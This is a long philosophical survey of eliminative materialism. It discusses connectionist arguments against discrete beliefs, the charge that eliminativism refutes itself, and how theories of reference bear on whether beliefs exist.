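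A mismatch between theories isn't enough to justify the move from step 4 to the last part of step 5. Ramsey and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding when the posits of a mistaken theory survive, as light did, and when they don't, as with caloric. They describe the decision as a judgment call, in which they compare the old theory's posits with the new one's and conclude that the old posits don't exist if the two seem "deeply and fundamentally different".

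The conclusion is conditional. Ramsey and colleagues did not argue that human memory works like Network A; they thought it was too early to tell. Someone who finds it absurd to deny that beliefs exist can accept the conditional and use it as an argument against connectionism. Ramsey and colleagues expected Fodor and Pylyshyn, severe critics of connectionism, to welcome the conclusion for that reason.

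Critics objected that Network A was a poor model of memory. Dennett and others doubted that anyone could train such a network on thousands of propositions. That doubt is weaker now that language models handle far more, though their success leaves open whether they store propositions separately. A better objection is that Henry can learn where the keys are by hearing it once, while Network A needs extensive retraining to take in a new sentence. Ramsey and colleagues reply that they "win by default" if connectionist models of memory are false, since a conditional with a false antecedent is true. But winning that way would tell us nothing about beliefs. The claim worth defending is that networks of this kind are incompatible with beliefs, which most of the replies deny.

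### Activation patterns and dispositions

The beliefs might be in the network but hard to find. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many places in a computer's memory, and someone inspecting the memory might never find it. Yet the sentence is functionally discrete, because someone who knew enough could erase it and leave the rest of the text intact. Ramsey and colleagues concede that Network A might contain a hidden code of this kind, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They think anyone who believes the network contains such a code should give some reason to expect it.

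Several people suggested that a belief might be a pattern of activation in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", for example, its four hidden units take the values (21, 75, 73, 12), and each of the other sentences produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last longer than these patterns do. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though you may not have thought about it until now. A network has only one pattern of activation at a time, and loses it when the next input arrives.

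Ned Block and Frank Jackson proposed that the belief could be something more durable, a disposition. Network A is always disposed to produce a certain pattern when it receives "Dogs have fur", just as a sugar cube is disposed to dissolve in water even while it is dry. Ramsey and colleagues agree that the disposition lasts, but they deny that it is discrete. The same weights underlie all the network's dispositions, so they see no way to say that one was active in a particular episode while another was not. If Clouseau's memory worked like this, there would be no fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train.

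Defenders of the language of thought may have a similar problem, because people have far too many beliefs for the brain to store a sentence for each. You presumably believed before reading this that no giraffe is taller than the Eiffel Tower, but your brain probably had not stored a sentence saying so. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, notes that Fodor and his allies therefore distinguish core beliefs, which the mind stores explicitly, from others that it is merely disposed to have. She says they have not explained how these dispositional beliefs come to play a role in thinking. If dispositions don't count as beliefs in a connectionist network, it is hard to see why they should count as beliefs in a language of thought.

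### Clark's counterfactual test

Clark accepted that a network might have no separate part for each belief, but he thought that individual beliefs could still be causes. According to Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark proposed that we identify the beliefs that caused an action by asking what would have happened without them. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. She would not have called if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, so that belief was a cause of her call. Her belief that cats have fur was not a cause, because she would have called without it. Clark finds the discreteness of beliefs in what the whole person would do, so it doesn't matter how thoroughly her brain mixes up the information.

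Stich replies with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train when he concluded that the butler was lying. Without that belief, he might have remembered instead that the hotel was closed, and he would still have concluded that the butler was lying. Clark's test then implies that the belief about the train did not cause his conclusion, although it did. Stich thinks such cases are common, because people often have several beliefs that would lead them to the same conclusion.

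This refutes the simple test, but the same difficulty arises for causes other than beliefs. Suppose two boys throw stones at a window, and the first stone breaks it just before the second would have. The first stone broke the window, even though the window would have broken without it. However, we can trace the path of each stone, and Stich can reply that a network contains nothing comparable to trace.

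Clark's test also requires us to say what a network would be like without a given belief, which is not straightforward. We could train Network A again without "Dogs have fur", but it might still answer that sentence correctly, as it did "Cats have legs".

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses a strategy similar to Clark's. It uses abstract descriptions of what a system computes to identify the system's causally relevant variables, and focuses mainly on deep neural networks. It also raises the worry that loose standards for matching such descriptions to a system would let us attribute too many representations to it. Clark's proposal is open to the same worry, because if a belief is discrete whenever we can describe the person as though it were, too many beliefs will count as discrete.

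### Forster and Saidel's counterexample

In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel try to answer the argument on its own terms. They find that it tacitly assumes that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode must be active too. They deny this, and built a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

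We can see how this might be possible with an even simpler network, which is not theirs. It has two inputs and one output, and the output is the first input times one weight plus the second input times another. We want it to give 3 for the input (1, 1) and 1 for the input (1, −1). Weights of 2 and 1 will do, since 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. These weights are the sum of two contributions:

- (1.5, 1.5), which gives the right output for the first input
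- (0.5, −0.5), which gives the right output for the second

Each contribution involves both weights. But if we subtract the second contribution, both weights become 1.5, and the network still gives 3 for the first input but gives 0 for the second, so it has lost only the second item. The second contribution also makes no difference to the network's response to the first input, because it adds 0.5 and takes away 0.5.

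Ramsey answered Forster and Saidel by arguing that no feature of their network is both causally discrete and truly distributed. Someone could similarly object that the network in the two-weight example contains only the numbers 2 and 1, and that the two contributions are just our way of dividing them up. I don't find this convincing, because we can use the division to predict what will happen if we change the weights in a certain way, which is the kind of thing we usually want to know about causes.

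A more serious limitation is that the example works neatly because the two inputs don't overlap in the relevant mathematical sense and the network only adds. In Network A, the codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur" each contain eight ones, six of them in the same positions, and the hidden units do more than add, so the weights may not divide neatly into one contribution per sentence. Distributed storage therefore doesn't by itself rule out discrete beliefs, contrary to what step 3 of the argument seems to assume, but we would have to examine a particular network to find out whether it has them. Ramsey was more inclined to agree with his critics about psychological kinds, and he revised the original claim.

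### Egan on what folk psychology leaves open

Egan agrees that in folk psychology beliefs are discrete inner causes with content, but she denies that folk psychology includes any claim about how the brain or its programs realize them. A discrete cause at one level of science need not correspond to a discrete structure at a lower level. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a distinct cause of the disease, though she thinks the structure realizing it may have no distinct role in biochemistry. This is a poor example, because biochemists had known for decades which small change in haemoglobin is responsible. Inflation is a better one. A general rise in prices can cause a strike, although it is spread over millions of individual prices. The same prices also determine whether housing has become more expensive relative to food, yet we can still ask which of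 the two changes angered the workers.

Egan supports her view of folk psychology with research on children, who by the age of six or seven are good at attributing beliefs and desires. There is no evidence that they have any opinion about how such states are stored. Adults also agree strikingly often about what other people believe, while knowing little about what beliefs are made of. Egan says that, for the purposes of everyday explanation, beliefs could be computational states, large neural structures or "some sort of mysterious soulstuff".

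Folk psychology could still be refuted on Egan's account. She imagines a robot that behaves just like a human because Martian scientists operate its limbs and speech organs by remote control. We could predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, but its own inner states would not be producing that behaviour, so Egan says folk psychology would be false of it. If most of the people around us were such robots, much of folk psychology would be false.

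Ramsey and colleagues could accept everything Egan says about children, because their argument does not require ordinary people to have a theory of memory storage. It needs only two premises. The first is that people assume Clouseau used one belief and not the other, and the second is that nothing in a distributed network could make this assumption true. Egan accepts the assumption, so her reply works only if a network without separate parts for separate beliefs can still make it true. Examples such as inflation show that something similar happens in other systems, so Ramsey and colleagues must explain why it could not happen in a network.

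Egan makes a similar reply to Martin Davies, who had argued from connectionism to eliminativism. Davies thought that when someone infers that Oscar is unmarried because he is a bachelor, and then infers the same about Elmer, common sense takes both inferences to come from a single inner state, her grasp of the concept of a bachelor. Distributed networks often have no such state. In a network Smolensky discussed, coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar produce similar patterns with no common part that represents coffee. Davies concluded that if people's minds work like that, people are not believers. Egan answers that common sense assumes a shared ability but leaves open what underlies it.

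In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan presents eliminativists with a dilemma. If folk psychology requires only that something realizes discrete beliefs, then connectionists have not shown that it is false. If it requires the machinery itself to consist of separate, sentence-like parts, they might have shown this, but nobody has shown that ordinary people assume such parts exist. He adds that when he introspects his spontaneous thinking, he mostly finds loose associations of half-formed ideas. If that were good evidence about how the mind works, he says, connectionism would win easily.

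### Stich's second thoughts

Clark later moved closer to Dennett. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*, Stich (1994) reports that Clark now rejected the idea that folk psychology must treat beliefs as straightforward causes. Clark held instead that a creature has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing sensible beliefs and desires to it, if it can recognize that it has misapplied a concept in the past, and if it sometimes has conscious experiences involving its concepts. He added the last two conditions to exclude cases such as the robot controlled by Martians.

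Stich objected that his cat almost certainly cannot judge that it has misapplied a concept, so Clark would have to say that ordinary people think the cat has no beliefs. Many members of Stich's family would insist that it does. But Stich saw that almost everyone in the debate, himself included, had made claims about what folk psychology assumes without doing research to find out. He pointed out that psychologists had discovered surprising things about people's everyday ideas of motion that nobody could have worked out by reflection alone, and he saw no reason to think that everyday ideas about the mind would be easier to uncover. If the existence of beliefs depended on what ordinary people think beliefs are, philosophers would have to do serious empirical work, though by then Stich was not at all convinced that it did.

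## The charge that eliminativism refutes itself

Some critics think they can reject eliminativism without studying folk psychology or the brain. They argue that nobody can put the view forward without doing something that shows it to be false. C. D. Broad raised an early objection of this kind against "pure materialism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that if people are wrong to think they have mental states, they misjudge, and a misjudgment is itself a mental state.

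### Asserting that there are no beliefs

The most familiar version of the objection starts from assertion:

1. An eliminativist sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs.
2. Anyone who sincerely asserts something believes it.
3. So the eliminativist believes that there are no beliefs.
4. So there is at least one belief, and eliminativism is false.

The sentence "There are no beliefs" does not contradict itself, and it was presumably true of the earth before life began. If the argument works, the eliminativist is like someone who says aloud, "I am not speaking," which could have been true, but not while she is saying it.

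Eliminativists reject line 2. They can agree that someone who says "There are no beliefs" in earnest differs from an actor who says it on stage, but they expect a better theory to explain the difference without mentioning beliefs. Michael Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism About Content*, calls the argument "footling" for this reason, although he thinks the evidence strongly favours the existence of beliefs. Line 3 describes the eliminativist with the concept she wants people to give up.

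Devitt also answers critics who say that eliminativists have no right to talk, since on their view all talk is gibberish. He thinks these critics confuse talking with the folk theory of talking. People digested food long before they had a correct theory of digestion, and they could likewise have been talking while holding a false theory of how they do it. The eliminativist recommends a new way of describing talk, and she can keep talking in the meantime.

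### Vital spirit

Churchland discussed a version of the objection that concerns meaning. His critics argued that a statement of eliminativism is meaningless unless it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate. If eliminativism is true, there are no such states, so the statement is meaningless and therefore not true. Churchland pointed out that this argument depends on a theory of meaning that takes folk psychology for granted. Anyone who finds the result absurd can reject that theory instead of eliminativism, and Churchland thought they should, given his other arguments against folk psychology.

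He illustrates the point with an analogy he credits to Patricia Churchland's paper on whether determinism refutes itself. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that living things differ from dead ones because they contain a substance called vital spirit. If someone at that time denied that vital spirit exists, a critic might reply that, if the denial is true, the speaker has no vital spirit and must be dead. Dead people can't make meaningful statements, so the critic concludes that we needn't take the denial seriously.

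The critic has assumed that nothing can be alive without vital spirit, which is exactly what the speaker disputes. One might object that vital spirit was never part of what "alive" means, whereas sincerely asserting something just is saying what one believes. An eliminativist can then give up the phrase "sincere assertion" along with "belief" and describe what she is doing in another way, though the analogy does not show that such a description exists. In the seventeenth century, nobody could explain in detail how the living differ from the dead without appealing to vital spirit. The person who denied vital spirit was still right, but his listeners had good reason to ask him for an alternative.

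Calling the simple argument question-begging does not make line 2 false. A critic may be more confident that people believe what they sincerely assert than of anything the Churchlands say about folk psychology, and she may reasonably reject eliminativism on that basis. But weighing one plausible claim against the case for eliminativism does not show that eliminativism is incoherent.

### Baker's demand for an alternative

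Lynne Rudder Baker, in *Saving Belief* (1987), argued that concepts such as belief are indispensable to our cognitive enterprises, and warned that eliminativists are committing "cognitive suicide". Her argument is harder to dismiss because it takes account of their promise to replace these concepts. She asks how they could explain assertion, error and justification without relying on the content of anyone's mental states. *The Self-Refutation Argument Against Eliminativism* (2006), a blog post sympathetic to her argument, sets out three things that a replacement for the ordinary account of assertion would have to explain:

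- how an assertion differs from other noises people make, such as coughs
- what makes one utterance an assertion that it is raining and another an assertion that it is snowing
- how a sincere assertion differs from a lie

Error raises a similar problem. Suppose a man puts salt in his tea because he takes it for sugar. We would ordinarily say he had a false belief about what was in the jar. An eliminativist must find another way to describe this mistake and distinguish it from a twitch that knocks salt into the cup. She also needs an account of error for her own position, since she thinks nearly everyone has been wrong about the mind.

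The remaining problem is justification. Suppose a neuroscientist says, after years of research, that there are no beliefs, and a man says the same words whenever a bell rings because a hypnotist trained him to. We would normally say that only the neuroscientist has reasons, meaning that she believes certain things about the brain and has concluded from them that there are no beliefs.

Churchland's first imagined future, in which the language areas of the brain project inner "solids" into sentences, suggests how an eliminativist might begin to answer Baker. An assertion, unlike a cough, could be a string of words produced by such a projection. The solid it came from could determine which assertion it is. A liar's words would differ from the ones her own state projects to. None of this mentions belief, so it is possible in principle to meet Baker's demands. But Churchland invented the science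 in the story, and it doesn't explain what makes the words "It is raining" about rain.

In the discussion that *The Self-Refutation Argument Against Eliminativism* reproduces, an eliminativist defends another proposal, which relies on inner maps of the kind Churchland came to favour. These maps can fit the world well or badly. On this proposal, someone whose map puts the station north of the river is lying if they tell a stranger that it is to the south. The blogger replies that if the inner states pick out propositions well enough to settle what a person is asserting, they are beliefs, whatever they look like in the brain. If they don't, they can't do what Baker requires.

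The eliminativist answers that a street map of San Diego can be accurate even though it doesn't obviously have a proposition as its content. He adds that leeches have neural maps of where something has touched them that guide their movements. If accuracy were enough for propositional content, we would have to explain leeches' behavior in terms of beliefs and desires.

His answer helps explain error, because it shows that a state can be accurate or inaccurate without being a belief. It helps less with lying. To tell whether the speaker lied about the station, we have to match her sentence with a particular feature of her map, and we used to do this with the that-clause in a belief report. The blogger's dilemma isn't decisive either, because it assumes that any state we can match with a sentence is a belief. Churchland's solids can be matched with sentences, but he denied that they were beliefs.

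Eliminativists can also distinguish the neuroscientist from the hypnotized man without using the concept of belief. If her experiments had come out differently, she would probably have said something else, whereas he would have said the same thing whatever anyone found out about the brain. But a fuel gauge also responds to the facts, and we don't say it has reasons, so a full account of justification would need more than this.

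Baker's questions therefore leave defenders of eliminativism with work to do, but do not refute it. Devitt similarly takes much of her discussion to show that eliminativism is implausible, and criticizes her for concluding from this that it is incoherent.

### Boghossian on truth

Paul Boghossian claimed in "The Status of Content" (1990) to have found an actual contradiction in the view that nothing has truth-conditional content. A sentence or thought has such content if there is some way the world has to be for it to be true. Boghossian thought that anyone who denies this content to thoughts must also deny it to sentences. Crispin Wright agrees in *Eliminative Materialism: Going Concern or Passing Fancy?* (1993), on the grounds that what a sentence means depends on conventions, which depend on what people believe and intend.

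We often state what sentences mean, for instance that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if snow is white. Boghossian asks what eliminativists about content should say about such statements, and one option is that they are all false. *Content and Justification*, a review of Boghossian's collected papers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains why this looks contradictory. A sentence can be false only if it has a truth condition that the world fails to meet. So if statements about truth conditions are false, they have truth conditions, although the eliminativist says that nothing does.

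Alternatively, eliminativists might say that these statements are neither true nor false because they don't describe anything. A. J. Ayer took this view of moral language. He thought that "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money, and that the rest works like a tone of horror. Boghossian argues that a similar view of statements about meaning leads to two incompatible conclusions:

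- The word "true" does not refer to a real property. Whether a sentence is true depends partly on its truth condition, so if having a truth condition is not a real property, being true is not one either.
- The word "true" does refer to a real property. If it did not, any meaningful statement could be called true or false, including statements about meaning. Someone who denies that they can be either must have a more substantial kind of truth in mind.

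The argument uses a distinction between deflationary and robust truth. On a deflationary view, calling a sentence true is just a way of asserting it. The word "true" is still useful, since someone who has forgotten what Goldbach's Conjecture says can agree with it by saying it is true. On a robust view, a sentence is true because of how its words are related to the world, and its truth can help explain, for example, why people who rely on it succeed.

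Devitt replies that eliminativists reject only robust truth and can use deflationary truth to state their view. They can claim that every sentence of the form "*S* has robust truth condition *p*" is false in the deflationary sense. To call a sentence false in this sense is only to assert its negation, so the claim means that no sentence *S* has a robust truth condition. It does not imply that the sentences it calls false have robust truth conditions themselves.

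Boghossian conceded that this criticism was "strictly correct", but he argued that eliminativists would still run into trouble elsewhere. Devitt and Rey (1991), in *Transcending Transcendentalism*, examine three claims that he attributes to them:

| Claim about sentences of the form "*S* has robust truth condition *p*" | Is it coherent? | Must eliminativists about content accept it? |
|---|---|---|
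| They are all robustly false | No | No |
| They are all false in the deflationary sense | Yes | Yes, if they accept deflationary truth |
| They have no robust truth conditions, and "has robust truth condition *p*" refers to no property in the robust sense | Yes | Yes |

Eliminativists should reject the claim that a sentence is robustly false, because robust falsity, like robust truth, requires a robust truth condition. Boghossian thinks it is also incoherent to deny that a sentence is robustly true, because the denial presupposes that "true" refers to a property. Devitt and Rey answer that an atheist can say that nothing is divine without supposing that "divine" refers to a property.

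An eliminativist could even give up truth and falsity altogether. Devitt calls such a person austere. She can still assert that snow is white, but she won't add that the sentence is true. Devitt mentions that Karl Popper came close to this practice before he learned of Alfred Tarski's work on truth. Boghossian objects that every declarative sentence must at least have a deflationary truth condition. Devitt and Rey find the austere position implausible, but they point out that this objection assumes there is a satisfactory notion of deflationary truth, which the austere eliminativist denies.

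Wright also finds no simple contradiction. He is interested in a more conciliatory view that keeps talk of beliefs but denies that it describes anything real. He accepts both of Boghossian's conclusions about "true" but thinks they conflict only if it is always a matter of fact which statements describe facts. Someone who holds the conciliatory view should deny this, because whether a statement describes a fact depends on its content, and on this view there are no facts about content. She can call her classification of statements "correct" without calling it true in a robust sense.

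This escape has drawbacks, as Wright acknowledges. The conciliatory view can itself be no more than correct, so we may be no more bound to accept it than an opinion about what is funny, however good the arguments for it. Wright also suspects that if there are no facts about content, there may be no facts about anything.

Eliminativists who rely on deflationary truth can say that folk psychology is false, meaning that people do not have beliefs and the other states it describes. But they can't use this falsity to explain why folk psychology fails, or explain the success of neuroscience by saying that neuroscientists describe the brain accurately in a robust sense. Because Churchland did not deny all representation, he can say that one theory fits the world better than another, as one map can, but he then needs to explain what this fit consists in.

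### What eliminativists still owe

Some firm opponents of eliminativism do not rely on the charge that it refutes itself. Lycan lists "cognitive suicide" among the arguments against the view but says his own case does not depend on it. Devitt thinks eliminativists must provide a very strong argument against folk psychology and another way to describe, explain and predict what people think and say. In 1990 he judged that nobody had come close to providing either.

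Some philosophers had attempted the second. Devitt's examples include the "B-states" that replace beliefs in Stich's 1983 book. Devitt and Rey mention Quine's behavioural account of language and Churchland's attempt to explain meaning through the positions of activity patterns in an abstract space. If one of these theories succeeded, eliminativists could use its terms to describe their own assertions. How much they must replace also depends on what they deny. Stich's theory could still use inner sentences and Churchland's could use maps, but someone who denies that anything has content can use neither until she has another account of them.

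Alexander Rosenberg (2022), in *How to be an Eliminativist*, denies that brain states have content, but he still counts self-refutation among three objections that eliminativists must answer. He thinks neuroscience now offers a real alternative to belief. Researchers can tell where a rat is, and which path it will take, from the order and strength with which certain cells in and around its hippocampus fire. Rosenberg concludes that these processes do for the rat what beliefs are supposed to do, although they are nothing like beliefs. When he says the cells carry information, he means only that their firing changes the probability that the rat is in a certain place.

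This is more substantial than Churchland's imaginary solids, and it covers some of the behaviour that people explain by saying an animal knows where it is. It does not yet answer Baker's question about error. If the cells fire as they usually do at the east end of a track while the rat is at the west end, we would naturally say that the rat has made a mistake. But if information is only a matter of probability, we can say so far only that a usually reliable sign has occurred in an unusual place. Rosenberg needs a further account of what makes this a mistake, and a longer one of what people are doing when they assert that there are no beliefs.

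## Reference: from a false theory to nonexistent beliefs

Many ancient and medieval astronomers thought that the stars sat on a transparent sphere that turned around the earth once a day. They were badly wrong about how far away the stars are, what they are made of and why they seem to move. Later astronomers stopped believing in the sphere but not in the stars, although both had been part of the same theory. Even if folk psychology is as bad a theory as the Churchlands think, beliefs may still exist, as the stars do.

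An eliminativist might object that people can see the stars, whereas beliefs are posits. But posits can also survive the theory that introduced them. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible, and the physicists who split one did not conclude that atoms did not exist.

### Lycan's diagnosis

In *Judgement and Justification* (1988), Lycan suggested that eliminativists had been tacitly assuming a description theory of reference when they inferred from the falsity of folk psychology that beliefs don't exist. On such a theory, a word refers to whatever fits the description its users give. If "belief" refers to whatever fits folk psychology's description, and nothing fits it, then "belief" refers to nothing.

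Churchland had argued that "belief" gets its meaning from the laws of folk psychology. That the word refers to whatever obeys those laws is a further assumption, but it seems so natural that it is easy to see why nobody stated it. Lycan agreed that "belief" is a theoretical term but rejected this assumption. He favoured a causal-historical theory, on which people can use a word to refer to something they describe almost entirely wrongly.

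### Fitting a description

According to *Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009), description theories usually hold that speakers associate a description with a word, and that the word refers to whatever fits the description, or fits it best. On these theories, if nothing comes close to fitting the description, the word refers to nothing.

For a theoretical term, the description can be a whole theory. Frank Ramsey had the basic idea, and Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis developed it. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, illustrates it with three assumptions that might define "atom":

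- Atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemical means can separate.
- Each element has its own kind of atom.
- Atoms of different kinds combine in simple whole-number ratios.

If we replace "atoms" with the variable *x* throughout, we get a condition *T*(*x*) that doesn't mention atoms. The definition is then

atoms = the things *x* such that *T*(*x*).

The word "atom" refers to the things that meet the condition if exactly one sort of thing does, and otherwise it refers to nothing. This definition does not guarantee that atoms exist. Chemists had to discover that something meets the condition, and they might have found that nothing does.

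"Belief" is harder to define because folk psychology explains beliefs and desires partly in terms of each other. Lewis's solution was to replace all such terms with variables at once. A very small piece of folk psychology might then become the claim that exactly one pair of states, *B* and *D*, meets two conditions. First, seeing that *p* normally puts a person in state *B* towards *p*. Second, a person who is in state *D* towards *p*, and in state *B* towards the claim that doing *q* will bring *p* about, tends to do *q*. If there is such a pair, "belief" refers to *B* and "desire" to *D*. The definition isn't circular, because it picks out both states through things we can already talk about, such as seeing and acting.

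If a word's referent had to fit the theory perfectly, a single false claim in the theory would mean that the word referred to nothing. Stich points out that eliminativism would then be true but trivial, since nobody thought folk psychology was right about everything. Our best scientific theories probably contain some false claims too, so the things they posit wouldn't exist either. Stich calls this "pan-eliminativism" and considers it mad.

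Lewis therefore required the referent to satisfy only most of the theory. If a theory makes three claims about something, the word refers to whatever satisfies at least two of them. Papineau likes this tolerance but sees two difficulties with the rule. First, it is unclear how to count claims, since "people form beliefs by seeing and hearing" could be one claim or two. Second, the rule gives every claim equal weight, although the claim that beliefs help to produce actions surely matters more than the claim that people forget some of them. Papineau suggests that a candidate should instead score points for each claim it satisfies, with more for the more important claims, and that the word refers to it if its score is high enough.

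A tolerant description theory suits eliminativists well. It makes their view a serious prediction, since small errors in folk psychology won't make it true.

Eliminativists still have to say which claims help to define "belief", and Lycan argues in a later paper that this leaves them with a dilemma. If any claim is true by definition, it is that someone who believes something is disposed to say so, other things being equal. But it is hard to imagine neuroscientists discovering that nobody is disposed to say anything. The claim that a believer has an inner state with the right content is a little easier to refute, but behaviourists deny it without seeming to contradict themselves, so it is probably not part of the definition. In general, the more clearly a claim helps to define "belief", the less likely science is to refute it.

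Lycan's dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a single defining claim. It is less serious on Papineau's scoring proposal, where "belief" could fail to refer because many claims about belief are false, even if none of them is essential. The eliminativist would then have to show that these failures are together enough to leave the word without a referent, which is harder than finding one mistake.

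### Going back to the source

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam persuaded many philosophers that description theories were wrong about a wide range of words. Kripke's best-known example concerns the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Many people know nothing else about him. Kripke asks us to imagine that a man called Schmidt wrote the proof, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit.

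Suppose someone in this imaginary situation says "Gödel was a great logician." The only description she associates with the name is "the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete", which fits Schmidt. According to a simple description theory, she is talking about Schmidt, and what she says may well be true. Kripke thought it obvious that she is talking about Gödel and has been misinformed about him. Most philosophers agreed, but later surveys found that many other people disagree.

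On a causal-historical theory, somebody first introduces a name for a person or thing. Other people learn the name from the first users and pass it on, and it keeps its referent as long as the chain of users is unbroken. Speakers' opinions about the referent don't determine what the name refers to. Putnam applied similar ideas to words for natural kinds, such as "water" and "tiger". People were talking about water long before anyone knew that it was H₂O, even when they thought it was one of four elements.

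Lycan thinks "belief" works in much the same way. In a passage Stich quotes, Lycan writes that the word "points dimly toward a natural kind that we have not fully grasped". He expects psychologists to find that the kind is some sort of information-bearing inner state, which may have few of the properties that common sense attributes to beliefs. Even then, beliefs would exist, and people would have been "just wrong about a lot of things" concerning them.

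Lycan and the eliminativist can therefore agree about the brain and still disagree about whether beliefs exist:

| | With a description theory | With a causal-historical theory |
|---|---|---|
| What "belief" refers to | Whatever fits enough of folk psychology | Whatever stands at the origin of the word's use |
| What scientists find | Nothing in people comes close to fitting folk psychology | Nothing in people comes close to fitting folk psychology |
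| What follows about the word | It refers to nothing | It may refer to an inner state that people have misdescribed |
| Conclusion | There are no beliefs | There are beliefs, and folk psychology is wrong about them |

The conclusion in the last column needs more support, because a causal-historical theory doesn't guarantee that anything suitable was there when the term was introduced. Nobody has ever pointed to a belief the way a parent can point to a child when naming her. In Sellars's story, Jones introduced thoughts by describing them as whatever goes on inside people when they act intelligently in silence. Physicists did something similar with the neutrino, which they named more than twenty years before anyone detected one. Papineau mentions "neutrino" as a difficulty for causal theories, since there was no neutrino at hand to name.

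A causal theorist can let a description fix a word's referent at the start, but whether the word refers to anything then depends largely on what the description includes. If Jones's word referred to any inner state that helps people to act sensibly, almost no scientific discovery could show that it was empty. But if he meant a single kind of state that guides both speech and action, his word might refer to nothing, since the brain may have separate systems for the two, as Stich suggested in 1983.

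Lycan also has a reason for resisting the eliminativist that doesn't depend on settling how "belief" refers. He argues in the later paper that any philosophical principle that leads from scientific results to the nonexistence of beliefs is less credible than the ordinary fact that Granny wants a beer and believes there is one under the sofa. This seems reasonable for now. However, such a principle might look more credible if it gave the right answers about demons, phlogiston and stars, so the two theories of reference are worth testing on such cases.

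### Phlogiston

Eighteenth-century chemists such as Joseph Priestley held that burning materials give off phlogiston. They said a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can't absorb any more phlogiston. We now know that the flame uses up oxygen, and almost everyone concludes that phlogiston never existed.

On a description theory, it follows easily that "phlogiston" refers to nothing, because nothing leaves every burning material and gradually fills the surrounding air as phlogiston was supposed to.

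The causal-historical theory has more difficulty. Stich cites Philip Kitcher's observation that chemists' remarks about phlogiston had many causal connections with oxygen. They watched oxygen combine with metals and candle wax, and they called these events the release of phlogiston. If reference depends on causal connections, we could say that phlogiston is real and is the gas we now call oxygen, and that Priestley was wrong about many things, including whether burning materials absorb or release it.

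Papineau agrees that causal theories wrongly give "phlogiston" a referent, but he thinks the referent would be air without oxygen. That is roughly what the chemists had in front of them when they said a jar was full of phlogiston. Their word had causal connections with both gases, and a theory based only on causal connections doesn't determine which one the word referred to. Papineau adds that "spirit possession" would refer to psychological disturbance, so people really would have been possessed.

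Ramsey, Stich and Garon had made the same complaint about Lycan's view in a footnote to their 1990 paper. If a word can keep its referent no matter how wrong its users are about it, it is hard to see how anyone could discover that a posit doesn't exist. The strictest description theory implies that almost no posits exist, while an unrestricted causal theory implies that nearly all of them do, including ones that science has rightly abandoned.

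Causal theorists need some restrictions anyway. Gareth Evans noticed that people once used "Madagascar" for a part of the African mainland. Everyone now uses the name for the island, and learning its history doesn't make us think we have been talking about the mainland. So a name's later use can outweigh its origin in determining what it refers to. Once causal theorists allow this, they can also say that "phlogiston" doesn't refer to oxygen, because its users were too firmly committed to the view that phlogiston leaves things as they burn.

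Ramsey and his colleagues thought the right theory would lie between the two extremes. A word might refer to its causal source only if the source also fits some of what people say about it. Whether "belief" refers would then depend on how good a fit is required, which is what the eliminativist and Lycan disagree about.

Stich acknowledges other options. Fred Dretske developed an informational theory, on which representations are about what they reliably carry information about, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. On the teleological theories of Ruth Millikan and Papineau, what a representation is about depends on its biological function. Both approaches would probably favour Lycan if our talk of beliefs tracks some real state of people, since the talk could carry information about that state, or have the function of tracking it, even if we misunderstand it. But anyone applying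 these theories would again have to explain why chemists' talk of phlogiston wasn't really about oxygen.

### Stich's first step back

By 1991 Stich thought the search for a theory between the extremes had been a mistake. If beliefs exist according to one theory of reference but not according to another, we need to know which theory is right. He now asked what would make a theory of reference right.

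Philosophers usually test theories of reference against people's judgments about cases. Kripke's Gödel example counts against description theories only because we judge that the speaker is talking about Gödel. Stich suggested that such judgments come from a tacit theory of reference, much as our sense that a sentence is ungrammatical comes from a tacit grammar. A philosopher's theory of reference would then be a psychological theory, and it would be right if it described the tacit theory correctly.

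But a tacit theory may not cover every case. People developed their everyday ideas about reference through ordinary talk about people, animals and places, and they rarely needed to decide whether a word still refers to anything when the theory that uses it is rejected. Stich proposed a test of whether they have a settled view. A person picks a central term from a theory they accept, then imagines scientists replacing the theory's claims, one by one, with incompatible ones. After each change, they ask whether the term still refers to anything. Stich found that most people who tried this no longer had clear intuitions once they imagined that the theory was seriously mistaken.

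Stich concluded that when a theory turns out to be seriously wrong, there is generally no fact about whether its terms refer. This is awkward for eliminativists, who spend most of their effort trying to show that folk psychology is seriously wrong. If they succeed, the question of whether "believes that *p*" refers to anything has no answer, but eliminativism requires the answer to be no. Stich therefore thought it very likely that eliminativism was neither true nor false.

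Stich admitted that his argument rested on an empirical claim for which he didn't have enough data. The claim also looks too strong. Most people readily say that there are no demons and no phlogiston, though demonology and the phlogiston theory were thoroughly wrong. People may become unsure partway through Stich's exercise but be sure again by the end.

Papineau reaches a similar conclusion about belief but can explain the clear cases. He thinks that some assumptions definitely help to define a theoretical term, some definitely do not, and others have no settled status. The unsettled assumptions usually cause no problems. For instance, nothing settles whether having a nucleus is part of the definition of "atom", but the same things count as atoms either way. Problems arise only when something satisfies the definite assumptions but not all of the unsettled ones.

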